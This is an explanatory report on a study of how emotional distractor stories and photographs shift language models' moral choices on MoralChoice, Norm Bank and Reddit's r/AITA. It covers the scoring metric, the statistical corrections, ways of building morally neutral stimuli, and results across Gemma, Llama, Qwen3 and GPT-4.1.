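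The MMAP averages the probabilities across answer orders before calculating the share. Calculating the share for each answer order first would give .60/.80 = .75 and .50/1.00 = .50, which average to .625, slightly higher than the MMAP. Averaging the probabilities first gives more weight to the answer order in which the model puts more probability on A and B, so anyone repeating the test needs to average first too.

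The MMAP might also barely change if a distractor makes a model stop following the answer format. A model that gives the two actions probabilities of .06 and .02 has the same MMAP as one that gives them .60 and .20, even though the first model would almost always reply with something else. Reporting the total probability of the two actions would show the difference.

A growing preference for one letter can also look like a moral change. Suppose a model gives the rule-following action a probability of .95 in both answer orders, so its MMAP is .95. After a long story, it leans towards answering A, and the probability becomes .98 when the rule-following action is A and .60 when it is B. The MMAP falls to .79. Averaging over the two orders stops a preference for A from favouring either action, but the preference still pulls the MMAP towards .50. In low-ambiguity scenarios, where most models start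 close to 1, this drop looks like worse moral judgement. Reporting each order separately would show whether the shift comes from the letters.

In high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions break some rule, so "rule-following" has to mean following the particular rule at issue. Refusing to help a dying mother end her life follows the rule against killing, but it may prolong her pain. A higher MMAP in these scenarios therefore doesn't mean a better answer.

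Norm Bank and r/AITA have more than two possible answers, so Shaw and colleagues reported the average probability of each one. For r/AITA, these probabilities need not add up to 100%. Even without a distractor, Llama's five verdicts total about 72%, and the rest went to other output. When one verdict becomes less likely, another therefore doesn't always become more likely.

### Separating a shift from chance

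MoralChoice scenarios differ greatly in how readily a model chooses the rule-following action, and these differences can obscure the effect of a distractor. Suppose a model's MMAP falls from .98 to .88 in the hit-and-run scenario and from .70 to .60 in a scenario about breaking a promise. The drop is .10 in both scenarios, but someone who ignored which scenario each score came from might attribute it to chance, because the scores within each condition are so widely spread.

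Shaw and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that can take account of such groupings. In a distractor test, it can treat each answer as the sum of four parts:

MMAP = overall average + effect of the condition + the scenario's own level + unexplained remainder

The "condition" is whether the distractor is negative, neutral, positive or absent. Its effect is called fixed because the experimenter wants to estimate it for these particular conditions. The scenario's level is called random because the scenarios are a sample of the many the experimenter could have used. A mixed-effects model can also give each distractor its own level, so that the effect of one unusually upsetting story isn't mistaken for an effect of negative stories in general. This matters when there are only ten stories of each kind.

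The next problem is the number of comparisons. Four conditions make six pairs, such as negative and neutral or positive and baseline. For the stories, Shaw and colleagues compared each pair in each of four models, across two groups of MoralChoice scenarios, three Norm Bank answers and five r/AITA verdicts, for a total of 240 comparisons. The photographs add 24 more.

Each comparison produces a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below .05. If no distractor had any effect, about 13 of the 264 comparisons would still be significant by chance, on average.

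The Holm–Bonferroni correction makes the test stricter to allow for this. It puts the *p*-values in order and multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. A corrected value can't be lower than the one before it or higher than 1. For three comparisons with *p*-values of .01, .02 and .04, the calculation is:

| Original *p*-value | Multiply by | Corrected *p*-value |
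|---|---|---|
| .01 | 3 | .03 |
| .02 | 2 | .04 |
| .04 | 1 | .04 |

All three remain significant. The older Bonferroni correction would multiply every value by three, giving .03, .06 and .12, leaving only the first significant. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm among the comparisons below 5%, but Holm's misses fewer real effects.

Using all 1,367 MoralChoice scenarios with 30 stories and a baseline, in both answer orders, would take 84,754 prompts for each model. With that many answers, even a shift of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant, so readers need the size of the shift as well as its *p*-value.

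## How can a stimulus be shown to be morally neutral?

Experimenters can show that a stimulus is morally neutral by asking people whether they see anything right or wrong in it. Ratings of valence and arousal don't measure this. To show that a distractor is morally irrelevant, experimenters must also have people judge it alongside the question the model will answer, because a story that is irrelevant to one question may be relevant to another.

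A distractor only has to be irrelevant to the task, but a morally neutral one makes the result easier to interpret. If the distractor contains no wrongdoing, any change in the model's answer is more likely to come from its emotional content.

### What emotion ratings miss

Two pictures can be equally unpleasant even if only one shows somebody doing wrong. In *Valence of emotions and moral decision-making*, Carmona-Perera, Martí-García and colleagues (2013) showed 95 adults 40 pictures from IAPS and other sources. Ten of the unpleasant pictures showed mutilations or people hurt in accidents, and another ten showed poverty or one person attacking another.

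The adults gave the two groups almost the same average valence (1.94 and 1.96 out of 9) and similar arousal (7.46 and 7.60), so an experimenter could not have told the accidents from the assaults by these ratings alone.

IAPS has no norms for moral content, so Carmona-Perera and colleagues collected their own. In a pilot study, 83 students rated 22 candidate pictures for "perceived moral content" from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the ten that scored above 7.5. The 95 adults later rated all 40 pictures on the same scale, and their ratings of those ten differed significantly from their ratings of the other 30.

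The pilot was meant to find pictures with moral content, but a distractor test needs pictures without it. A significant difference in scores doesn't show that the lower-scoring pictures are neutral. If assaults averaged 9 and accidents averaged 5, the difference would be significant, but the accidents would still have a good deal of moral content. Experimenters who want neutral pictures also need to set a maximum score.

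### A death in the family and a broken promise

A screen for wrongdoing would still let some relevant distractors through. Suppose the model must judge someone who promised to drive a friend to the airport and didn't turn up. Each of these stories could come first:

| Story about the driver | Morally neutral? | Relevant to the broken promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Untangled their hair after a party | Yes | No |
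| Lost their father that morning | Yes | Yes, it may excuse them |
| Saw a stranger steal a bicycle last week | No | No |
| Learned that the friend had lied about needing a lift | No | Yes, it may release them from the promise |

Most people would forgive the driver after hearing about the father's death, but that death would have no bearing on whether a stranger should cheat in an exam. An experimenter therefore can't show that a distractor is irrelevant by looking at the distractor alone.

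A distractor can become relevant by providing an excuse, but also in other ways. A photograph of a flooded road might explain why the driver never arrived. In a pleasant story about a long dinner, drinking plenty of wine would be a good reason not to drive at all, so positive distractors need checking too.

The emotions of people in a scenario can be moral reasons. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details to high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios, including vivid descriptions of suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, the emotional details made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. This is reasonable if, in a hostage scenario, terrified screams are evidence that the hostages are suffering more than the original scenario implied, whereas a bad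 smell that the rescuer noticed earlier in the day is not evidence about the hostages at all.

Each person in the survey saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could adjust one answer to match another. Experimenters could use the same design to find out whether a distractor changes people's answers, but not whether it is relevant. The lawnmower in Mathews and Canon's experiment seems to have stopped men from helping, though it gave them no reason not to help. To test for relevance, experimenters have to ask people whether the distractor gives a reason for or against either action.

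### Reading the published distractors

Shaw and colleagues print one negative, one neutral and one positive story in full. The negative story is about a drunk man outside a train station. You try not to attract attention, but he grabs your sleeve, and you turn your face away and hold your breath while he explains something you can't follow.

The story has some moral content. Grabbing a stranger is at least a small wrong, even if the man is too drunk to deserve much blame. Some readers may be more critical of "you", since the man may need help and you hope he will go away.

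Whether any of this is relevant depends on the scenario. It doesn't affect whether a programmer should report a security flaw. Before the hit-and-run scenario, it could give a weak reason for caution, since someone who has just been grabbed may be wary of approaching another stranger. That would hardly justify ignoring an injured person, but it is more of a reason than something neutral, such as a plate of cucumber sandwiches, would give.

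Another, simpler explanation for a model ignoring the victim after this story is that it is keeping the character consistent. "You" have just avoided a stranger who may have needed help, and now "you" must choose between helping a stranger and ignoring them. A consistent character would ignore the victim, even if the unpleasant smell had no effect on the model.

In the published neutral and positive stories, "you" are alone, brushing out a hairdo or reading the newspaper over breakfast. The negative story is about a messy roommate, so the three examples differ in social conflict as well as valence. They may also differ morally, because a roommate who doesn't care about cleanliness may be leaving the work to you. If most of the negative stories contain somebody who behaves badly and few of the others do, experimenters can't separate the effect of unpleasantness from that of bad behaviour.

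The photograph of garbage may remind viewers of littering, which is often illegal, and one of Gert's rules is to obey the law. A photograph of full bins awaiting collection would be less likely to suggest littering than one of rubbish scattered over a beach.

Disgusting pictures may also have moral content that doesn't depend on anybody's behaviour. According to Moral Foundations Theory, an influential account in psychology, people's moral judgements draw on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) describes purity as a concern with avoiding disease, for instance through rules about sex and food. If the theory is right, rotting garbage and the smell of urine could arouse a moral concern even when nobody is to blame.

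MoralChoice is based on Gert's list of rules, which has no rule about purity, so the garbage looks more neutral by that standard than by Moral Foundations Theory, which includes purity. Shaw and colleagues use both standards, because they look for the five foundations in the models' explanations on r/AITA. A rise in explanations that mention purity would be hard to interpret if many of the negative stories were about filth.

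Psychologists disagree about Moral Foundations Theory, and Crone and colleagues don't commit themselves to its claim that the five concerns are innate. Experimenters can avoid the dispute by including unpleasant distractors that aren't disgusting, such as a cracked phone screen or a leaking ceiling. If these have the same effect as garbage, purity probably doesn't explain it.

Shaw and colleagues concede that irrelevance is subjective, which is a good reason to ask more people. Psychologists can measure valence, which is also subjective, by averaging many people's ratings, and SMID uses the same method for moral content.

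### How SMID was made

Crone and colleagues created SMID because researchers in moral psychology mostly relied on small, barely tested collections of texts. To keep their own ideas about morality from deciding what went in, Crone and colleagues asked 476 online workers to find most of the pictures. About a tenth of the workers were in India and the rest in the United States. Each searched Wikimedia Commons and Flickr for ten pictures of each of two moral ideas, such as theft, politeness, contamination or cruelty in the animal kingdom.

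This produced 4,092 usable pictures, and the researchers added 362 of their own. They then removed 728 pictures whose licences were too restrictive. Another 285 workers screened the rest, with at least five people checking each picture. The researchers dropped pictures with famous people, prominent text or logos, and non-photographs such as cartoons, which left 2,941.

The raters were 1,812 online workers in the United States and 904 psychology students in Melbourne. Together they made 820,525 judgements, about 35 per picture on each of eight five-point scales. At least five American liberals, five conservatives and five people with other views rated each picture on every scale.

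Two of the scales measured valence and arousal. On a third, people rated whether the picture showed something "immoral/blameworthy" or "moral/praiseworthy". The other five measured how much the picture made them think of each moral foundation.

The morality scale and the foundation scales can give different results. A photograph of an empty hospital bed might score 3 for morality, the middle of the scale, because it shows nothing to praise or blame, but score high for care. A picture is a safer neutral distractor if it scores near 3 for morality and low on all five foundations.

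Crone and colleagues call a picture morally bad if its average morality rating is below 2.5, good if it is above 3.5, and neutral otherwise. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), which uses SMID to help a model recognise inappropriate images, reports 962 bad pictures and 712 good ones. That leaves 1,267 neutral ones.

Some of these pictures are neutral only on average. Crone and colleagues found that the standard deviations of pictures' morality ratings ranged from about zero to about 1.5 points, and they suggest several reasons why people might disagree about a picture. It may be ambiguous, like a photograph that could show either a fight or a game. Viewers may have mixed feelings about it, or they may agree on what is happening but disagree about whether it is wrong.

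SMID also reports the share of raters who placed each picture above, below and exactly at the midpoint, so experimenters can avoid pictures that divide people and choose ones that most people placed at the midpoint.

### Can a picture be unpleasant and morally neutral?

Unpleasant pictures with no moral content are rare in SMID, because people rated most of them as immoral. Valence and morality ratings correlated at .87, according to Hopp, Jargow and colleagues (2024), in *The Dutch moral foundations stimulus database*. When Hopp and colleagues collected new ratings of 120 SMID pictures in the Netherlands, the correlation was .73.

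A correlation of .87 means the two ratings share about 76% of their variation (.87²). If we assume the ratings follow bell curves, we can estimate how many unpleasant but morally neutral pictures this leaves. Since 962 of the 2,941 pictures are morally bad, the boundary between bad and neutral would be about 0.45 standard deviations below the average morality rating.

A picture whose valence is *z* standard deviations below average would have an expected morality rating .87*z* standard deviations below average. Individual pictures would vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − .87²), or .49. These figures give the chance that a picture is morally neutral:

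| Valence, in standard deviations below average | Expected morality, in standard deviations below average | Chance of being neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.4% |

By this estimate, about 470 pictures in SMID are more than one standard deviation below average in valence, and only 30 or so of those are morally neutral. About three of the 200 most unpleasant pictures would be morally neutral. An experimenter could find ten mildly unpleasant neutral distractors but would struggle to find ten strongly unpleasant ones.

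Some of those 30 would probably fail on the foundation scales. Crone and colleagues found that unpleasant pictures tended to make people think of care or purity, and that pleasant pictures did so less often. More arousing pictures also tended to have more moral content, which makes it harder to match neutral distractors on arousal. Crone and colleagues planned to add more pictures that are emotional but morally neutral.

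However, the correlation may be so high partly because the workers who submitted photographs were looking for pictures of moral ideas, so they were more likely to submit one of a beating than one of a burst pipe. Valence and morality might be much less closely related in a collection of ordinary objects and scenes.

Collecting moral ratings for the OASIS photographs would therefore be better than taking distractors from SMID. Rating the 420 photographs of objects and scenes 35 times on each of six scales, the morality scale and the five foundation scales, would take 88,200 judgements, about a tenth of the number in SMID.

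A model could do some of the early screening by flagging photographs with obvious moral content, so that people would have fewer to rate. *MoralCLIP* (2025) describes one possible model, a version of CLIP that researchers trained further on 2,401 SMID pictures they had labelled as showing vice, virtue or neither for each foundation. Such a model could still miss a moral meaning that people would notice, so people should rate every photograph that an experimenter plans to use.

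### Writing unpleasant stories without wrongdoing

Morally neutral but unpleasant stories are easier to obtain than such pictures, because writers can leave wrongdoing out of a story. In *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, Shirai and Watanabe (2024) tested 390 short episodes in Japan. Most described moral or immoral behaviour, but 30 described bad events that didn't involve dealings with other people. Another 60 or so were pleasant or ordinary and had no moral theme. At least 100 people rated each episode.

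On scales from 1 to 9, the 30 bad events had an average valence of 3.43 and an average morality of 4.99, almost exactly the midpoint. The morality averages for individual events ranged only from 4.59 to 5.41. Yet across all the episodes, valence and morality correlated at .96, more strongly than in SMID. A collection can therefore contain a useful group of unpleasant but morally neutral items even when valence and morality are highly correlated across the whole collection.

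The bad events were milder than the episodes about harming people, which had an average valence of 1.89, but they were still below Shaw and colleagues' cut-off of 4 for negative stories. The pleasant episodes were slightly less morally neutral, with an average morality of 5.83, so experimenters should check positive stories as carefully as negative ones.

Shirai and Watanabe asked about the morality of the main character. In the story about the drunk man, the main character is "you", so that question would miss much of what is wrong. Raters of distractor stories should say whether anyone in the story does something right or wrong.

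### How close to the middle is close enough?

A picture's average rating can be close to the midpoint by chance, so a narrow cut-off is useful only if the ratings are precise. Hopp and colleagues chose 20 neutral SMID pictures with average morality ratings between 2.9 and 3.1 and low ratings on every foundation. Half were arousing and half were calm. The 95% margin of error for an average rating is:

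1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of raters)

With 35 raters and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is 0.33 points, so a picture rated 3.0 could have a true average of 2.7 or 3.3. To reduce the margin to 0.1, experimenters would need about 384 raters. They need far fewer when people agree that a picture is neutral. If nearly everyone chooses the midpoint and the standard deviation is only 0.3, 35 raters are enough to reach that margin.

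Once experimenters have chosen a range that counts as neutral, they should check that the whole margin of error around a picture's average rating lies inside it. Finding no significant difference from the midpoint isn't enough, because a study with very few raters would find none for almost any picture.

Moral ratings can also differ between groups of people. In the Dutch ratings, 16 of Hopp and colleagues' 20 neutral pictures were again among the 20 with the lowest foundation ratings, but 12 of the 100 pictures they had chosen as moral or immoral fell on the opposite side of the midpoint. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each picture had only about 22 Dutch raters, but they are a good reason to collect new ratings from the people whose judgements matter for the test.

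People's expectations can also influence their ratings. Ma and Lauwereyns (2024), in *Predictive cues elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation*, showed 30 people in Japan 180 SMID pictures. Before each picture, participants saw either a cue suggesting that it would be moral or immoral, or a question mark, which gave no hint. On a scale from −10 to +10, neutral pictures received an average rating of 1.26 after the moral cue, 0.59 after the question mark and −0.26 after the immoral cue.

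These changes are small on a 20-point range, but they moved the average from slightly moral to slightly immoral. A moral scenario might have a similar effect on the picture beside it. Someone reading about a hit-and-run could see a photograph of roadside garbage as a sign of a neglected and dangerous street, although they would have called it neutral on its own.

### Checking distractors and scenarios together

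In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a language model to alter 2,939 dilemmas from r/AITA. Some of the changes were meant to be morally irrelevant, such as a different time of day or an extra sentence. Two reviewers examined 100 of the altered dilemmas and agreed that every one kept its central moral conflict, and 94% passed all five checks.

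If the 100 dilemmas were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain no failures. Among the nearly 30,000 altered dilemmas in the study, a 3% rate would mean nearly 900 failures, and the sample couldn't identify which dilemmas they were.

A detail can also be morally relevant even if it keeps the central conflict. If the driver's father has died, the driver and the friend left waiting are still in conflict, but the driver deserves less blame. Raters in a distractor test should look for new moral reasons as well as changes to the conflict.

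The following example shows how experimenters could do this. All of its numbers are invented.

The experimenters begin with 40 stories, half of them unpleasant and half emotionally neutral. Forty people rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether anyone in each story does something right or wrong. They also rate how much the story makes them think of each moral foundation. A story passes if its morality rating, including the full margin of error, is between 2.5 and 3.5 and its average rating for every foundation is below 2. From those that pass, they choose six unpleasant stories and match each with an emotionally neutral one.

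Pairing the 12 stories with 50 moral scenarios makes 600 pairs. Five people judge each pair, so 100 people could judge them all by taking 30 pairs each. For each pair, they answer one question: "Does anything in the story give a reason for or against either action?" The instructions explain that a reason concerns what someone should do. Otherwise, raters might say yes because a bad mood makes someone likely to behave badly.

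A few extra pairs have obvious answers, such as the father's death before the broken promise. If many raters see no reason in these pairs, the experimenters know that the instructions are unclear or that the raters aren't paying attention.

Before testing the model, the experimenters decide to reject any pair in which two or more of the five raters see a reason. With so few raters, this rule will sometimes keep a pair that should be rejected. If half of all people would see a reason in a pair, there is a 19% chance that no more than one of the five raters will say so. With ten raters, the chance that no more than two will say so is about 5%.

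The experimenters also report how well the raters agree. Simple percentages can be misleading here, because most pairs are clearly irrelevant and two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Second rater sees a reason | Second rater sees none |
|---|---|---|
| First rater sees a reason | 8 | 6 |
| First rater sees none | 6 | 80 |

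They agree on 88% of the pairs. But each sees a reason in 14% of them, so they would agree on about 76% by chance (.14 × .14 + .86 × .86). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieve:

κ = (.88 − .76) / (1 − .76) = .50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement we'd expect from chance, so these raters agree only moderately. Related statistics can measure agreement among five raters. Such a statistic would show readers how subjective the judgments of irrelevance were for these stories and scenarios.

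Yes-or-no questions help raters agree. In a study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two people sorted models' free-form advice into five verdicts, with a kappa of .57. Kappa rose to .76 when the verdicts were reduced to whether the narrator was at fault.

Next, the experimenters compare the model's MMAP after each unpleasant story with its MMAP after the matching neutral story, using the same scenario. There are 300 such comparisons. If either story fails the relevance check for a scenario, they drop the whole comparison, so that both conditions still contain the same scenarios. They then repeat the analysis:

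| Comparisons included | Number | Average change in MMAP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | −8 points |
| At most one of five raters sees a reason in either pair | 250 | −4 points |
| No rater sees a reason in either pair | 180 | −3 points |

The 50 comparisons that failed the check must have had an average change of −28 points, since (300 × −8 − 250 × −4)/50 = −28. They were a sixth of the comparisons but accounted for more than half of the total effect. The model may have been responding there to something that people also regard as a reason. The average change of −4 points in the other 250 comparisons is harder to defend, because those comparisons passed the check.

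The experimenters should also compare the emotion ratings of the stories they kept and dropped. A very upsetting story is more likely to seem like an excuse, so removing relevant pairs may also remove the most emotional stories. If the dropped stories were much more unpleasant, the effect might be smaller only because the remaining distractors were weaker. Choosing stories of similar valence before the relevance check would reduce this problem.

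Checking all 30 stories in Shaw and colleagues' test against all 1,367 MoralChoice scenarios would be a much larger job, with 41,010 pairs. Five raters per pair would make 205,050 judgements, a quarter of the number Crone and colleagues collected for SMID. It would take fewer judgements to check a random sample from each type of scenario first, then check every pair only in the types where raters often see a reason, such as scenarios about helping strangers.

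## How far did the distractors shift the models' judgements?

Unpleasant stories made all four main models less likely to choose the better action in clear-cut moral choices. The average drop was about 30 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B, 12 in Qwen3 4B, 2 in Gemma 3 4B and 1 in GPT-4.1. Unpleasant photographs shifted the choices of the two models that received them by little more than one point. In Llama, emotionally neutral stories caused a drop about two-thirds as large as unpleasant ones did, so unpleasantness can explain only about a third of Llama's drop.

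### Stories before clear-cut choices

Shaw and colleagues measured each model's MMAP, the rule-following action's share of the probability that the model gives to the two actions. These are the averages for low-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios, as percentages:

| Story | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.55 | 96.20 | 97.98 | 99.82 |
| Positive | 98.07 | 74.69 | 99.05 | 99.71 |
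| Neutral | 97.91 | 75.71 | 98.79 | 99.64 |
| Negative | 95.81 | 66.51 | 86.09 | 98.75 |

Adding a neutral story lowers Llama's MMAP by 20.5 points, and replacing it with a negative story lowers the score by another 9.2. For Qwen3, adding a neutral story raises MMAP by 0.8 points, and replacing it with a negative one then lowers the score by 12.7. The first change measures the effect of adding any story, and the second measures the additional effect of an unpleasant one.

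Llama and Qwen3 seem to have different weaknesses. Stories of any kind, even pleasant ones, disrupted Llama's choices, while Qwen3's choices got worse only after unpleasant stories.

This split depends on the neutral stories being neutral, and at least one is doubtful. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reprint it in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, where they used the same 30 stories to test newer models. In that story, "you" enjoy a fine morning and a good breakfast, but then get a bad seat in class, can't pay for lunch and go home angry. Shaw and colleagues meant to leave out stories whose valence changes partway through. If several neutral stories end like this one, the first step includes some of the effect of unpleasantness. But that can't explain most of Llama's drop, because positive stories lowered its MMAP by 21.5 points, slightly more than neutral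 ones did.

The paper's abstract states that distractors can shift models' moral judgements "by over 30%". Llama's drop of 29.7 points is 31% of its baseline, so the figure is fair as a proportion. But Llama was the most affected of the four models, and most of its drop had little to do with emotion, since the largest difference between negative and neutral stories for any model was 12.7 points, for Qwen3.

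GPT-4.1 dropped by only one point after an unpleasant story, but its probability share for the worse action rose about sevenfold, from 0.18% to 1.25%. Qwen3's share also rose about sevenfold, from 2.0% to 13.9%. If the models picked their answers according to these shares, GPT-4.1 would choose the worse action about 107 more times in 10,000, and Qwen3 nearly 1,200 more times.

Different patterns can also produce the same average. GPT-4.1 might have completely reversed its choice in about one case in a hundred, or become slightly less certain in every case. Only the first would change the answers that users usually see, so it would help to know how often the more probable action changed.

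### Dilemmas without a clear answer

In high-ambiguity scenarios, where both actions break some rule, the shifts were smaller:

| Story | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.83 | 56.09 | 63.87 | 70.88 |
| Positive | 65.90 | 52.25 | 69.13 | 71.81 |
| Neutral | 65.29 | 52.27 | 66.94 | 71.69 |
| Negative | 62.87 | 51.24 | 61.42 | 70.01 |

Negative stories gave the lowest MMAP in every model, but the drop from the baseline was at most 4.9 points. Neutral stories alone were again enough to produce most of Llama's drop.

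Positive stories raised the MMAP in three of the four models, as Shaw and colleagues had predicted, but neutral stories raised it too. In Qwen3, positive stories raised it by 5.3 points and neutral ones by 3.1. In the other three models, the effects of positive and neutral stories differed by less than one point. The evidence that pleasant stories improve adherence to moral rules is therefore much weaker than the evidence that unpleasant ones reduce it.

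Shaw and colleagues were surprised to find a consistent pattern in dilemmas with no clearly better answer. They suggest the pattern may reflect an imbalance in the scenarios or in the rules annotators assigned to them. For instance, the rule-following action might usually be the more cautious one, such as refusing to kill a gang leader to save hostages. A story that made a model less cautious would then lower its MMAP even if the model's moral preferences had not changed.

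The results for individual moral rules varied between models, with no general tendency to favour one moral value over another. Llama's MMAP fell fairly evenly across the rules. In high-ambiguity scenarios, Qwen3 became less likely to keep promises after every kind of story, but more likely to follow the rules against causing pain, disabling people, and taking away their freedom or pleasure. In low-ambiguity scenarios, only negative stories made Qwen3 less likely to keep promises or more likely to deprive people of pleasure.

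### Photographs compared with stories

Gemma 3 4B is the only model that received both photographs and stories. The two rows for each type of scenario come from separate runs, so their baselines differ slightly:

| Scenarios | Distractor | None | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ambiguity | Stories | 97.55 | 98.07 | 97.91 | 95.81 |
| Low-ambiguity | Photographs | 97.42 | 97.76 | 97.69 | 96.28 |
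| High-ambiguity | Stories | 63.83 | 65.90 | 65.29 | 62.87 |
| High-ambiguity | Photographs | 63.93 | 64.90 | 64.35 | 62.79 |

Negative photographs lowered Gemma's MMAP by 1.1 points from the baseline in both low- and high-ambiguity scenarios. Compared with neutral photographs, they lowered it by 1.4 points in low-ambiguity scenarios and 1.6 points in high-ambiguity scenarios. Negative stories lowered it by 2.1 and 2.4 points compared with neutral stories, so the photographs had about two-thirds of the effect of the stories.

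This gap is much smaller than the one between 30 points for stories and one point for photographs, which compares different models. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, which had the largest drops after stories, take only text, so they couldn't be tested with photographs. GPT-4.1 can take images, but Shaw and colleagues gave it only stories. Gemma was barely affected by either kind of distractor, so its results don't show whether photographs would have a large effect on a model that is easily distracted by stories.

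Of the four comparisons between negative photographs and the baseline, two for each model, only Gemma's drop in low-ambiguity scenarios was significant. Qwen3-VL 4B's MMAP after negative photographs was no more than about 1.2 points below the baseline in either type of scenario.

Yet in low-ambiguity scenarios, the difference between negative and neutral photographs was highly significant in both models. This seems odd, because the changes are all small, but the baseline has only one result per scenario while each group of photographs has ten. Suppose there are *N* scenarios and the results vary around each scenario's own level with a standard deviation of σ. If we treat the ten results as independent, the standard errors of the two differences are:

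negative − baseline: σ√(1/(10*N*) + 1/*N*)

negative − neutral: σ√(1/(10*N*) + 1/(10*N*))

The first is about 2.3 times the second. A one-point difference between negative and neutral photographs can therefore be significant when a one-point difference from the baseline is not. Repeating the baseline question would not help much if the model gave the same probabilities each time, but experimenters could vary its wording or use more scenarios.

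In high-ambiguity scenarios, Qwen3-VL's MMAP changed significantly from the baseline after positive and neutral photographs but not after negative ones, so unpleasantness does not explain the change. MMAP did not differ significantly between the positive and neutral photographs.

### Who is to blame on Reddit?

In the r/AITA test, a model reads someone's account of a conflict and decides who was at fault. Shaw and colleagues expected negative stories to make models more disapproving. An early version of their paper counted the verdicts for 250 posts. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave each verdict with no story, then after neutral stories, then after negative ones:

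| Model | Only the poster is to blame | Only the other party is to blame | Both are to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.4 → 17.4 → 16.8 | 83.6 → 79.2 → 74.3 | 0.0 → 3.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.4 → 52.2 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 35.7 → 46.1 | 7.2 → 11.9 → 16.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.0 → 21.7 → 13.5 | 47.6 → 73.9 → 80.3 | 4.4 → 4.4 → 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.8 → 5.8 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 87.6 → 86.7 | 1.6 → 3.2 → 4.3 |

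As predicted, all four models blamed both people more often after negative stories (last column), but the increase was significant only in Gemma and Llama. GPT-4.1's baseline figure of 1.6% represents just four posts, and its verdicts did not vary significantly with the type of story.

The largest shifts went against the prediction. After negative stories, Llama and Qwen3 blamed only the poster about 35 percentage points less often than with no story. The revised paper reports average probabilities instead of counts, and Qwen3's probability of blaming only the poster fell by a similar amount, from 48.52% to 12.37%. The share of replies that blamed the poster, either alone or together with the other person, also fell, from 52% to 20% for Qwen3 and from 80% to 54% for Llama.

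Llama and Qwen3 shifted blame from the poster to the person the poster was complaining about, rather than becoming more forgiving in general. The share of replies that blamed the other party, alone or with the poster, rose from 27% to 63% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen3.

Much of this shift also occurred after neutral and positive stories. Qwen3 blamed only the poster in 48.0% of replies with no story, 23.1% after positive stories and 21.7% after neutral ones. Negative stories lowered the figure by only about 8 points more. On MoralChoice, however, neutral stories did not harm Qwen3's performance. The different question or the story's place in the system message could explain this.

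Shaw and colleagues also scored the models' explanations on the five moral foundations, such as care and fairness. The average scores typically changed by less than 2%, even in models whose verdicts changed a lot. This may be because the scores measure which values an explanation mentions but not whom it blames. For example, "You treated your friend unfairly" and "your friend treated you unfairly" both appeal to fairness but support opposite verdicts.

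### Model size and training

In follow-up tests, Shaw and colleagues gave the stories to smaller models and to base models, which have not had instruction tuning. The table uses the same two steps as before, again for low-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios. All figures except the baseline MMAP are in percentage points.

| Model | Baseline MMAP (%) | No story to neutral | Neutral to negative | Total change |
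|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 91.1 | 0.0 | −13.7 | −13.7 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 48.6 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | −20.5 | −9.2 | −29.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.9 | +1.0 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | +0.8 | −12.7 | −11.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.7 | −5.2 | −3.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80.8 | −9.5 | −4.6 | −14.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 72.3 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −10.0 |
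| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 72.3 | −0.9 | −4.2 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 65.5 | −5.3 | −1.4 | −6.7 |

The total change was not consistently related to model size. Gemma 3 1B was much more affected than Gemma 3 4B, but Llama 3.2 1B was much less affected than Llama 3.2 3B. The smallest Gemma model, with 270 million parameters, did slightly better after negative stories. This hardly counts as a reversal, because its MMAP was already close to the 50% expected from random choices, so it had no clear preference for the better action to begin with. Llama 3.2 1B also started with a much lower MMAP than Llama 3.2 3B, which left it less room to fall.

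The total drop was similar in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, at 14.0 and 11.9 points, but it was split differently between the two steps. Most of the smallest model's drop came with neutral stories, while the largest model's drop came only with negative ones.

Instruction tuning also had mixed effects. The tuned versions of Llama and Qwen3 changed more than their base versions, while the tuned Gemma changed less. All three base models started at 72% or lower, so their preferences were weaker and had less room to fall. With three families and such different baselines, these tests can't show whether instruction tuning generally makes models more distractible.

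### Telling a model to ignore the story

To try to reduce the effects, Shaw and colleagues used the system message to tell the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. They concluded that the effects remained similar in size. The results for negative stories support this for Llama, whose drop from the baseline went from 29.7 points to 31.1, and for GPT-4.1, whose drop went from 1.1 to 0.8, but Qwen3 4B's drop shrank from 11.9 points to 1.8.

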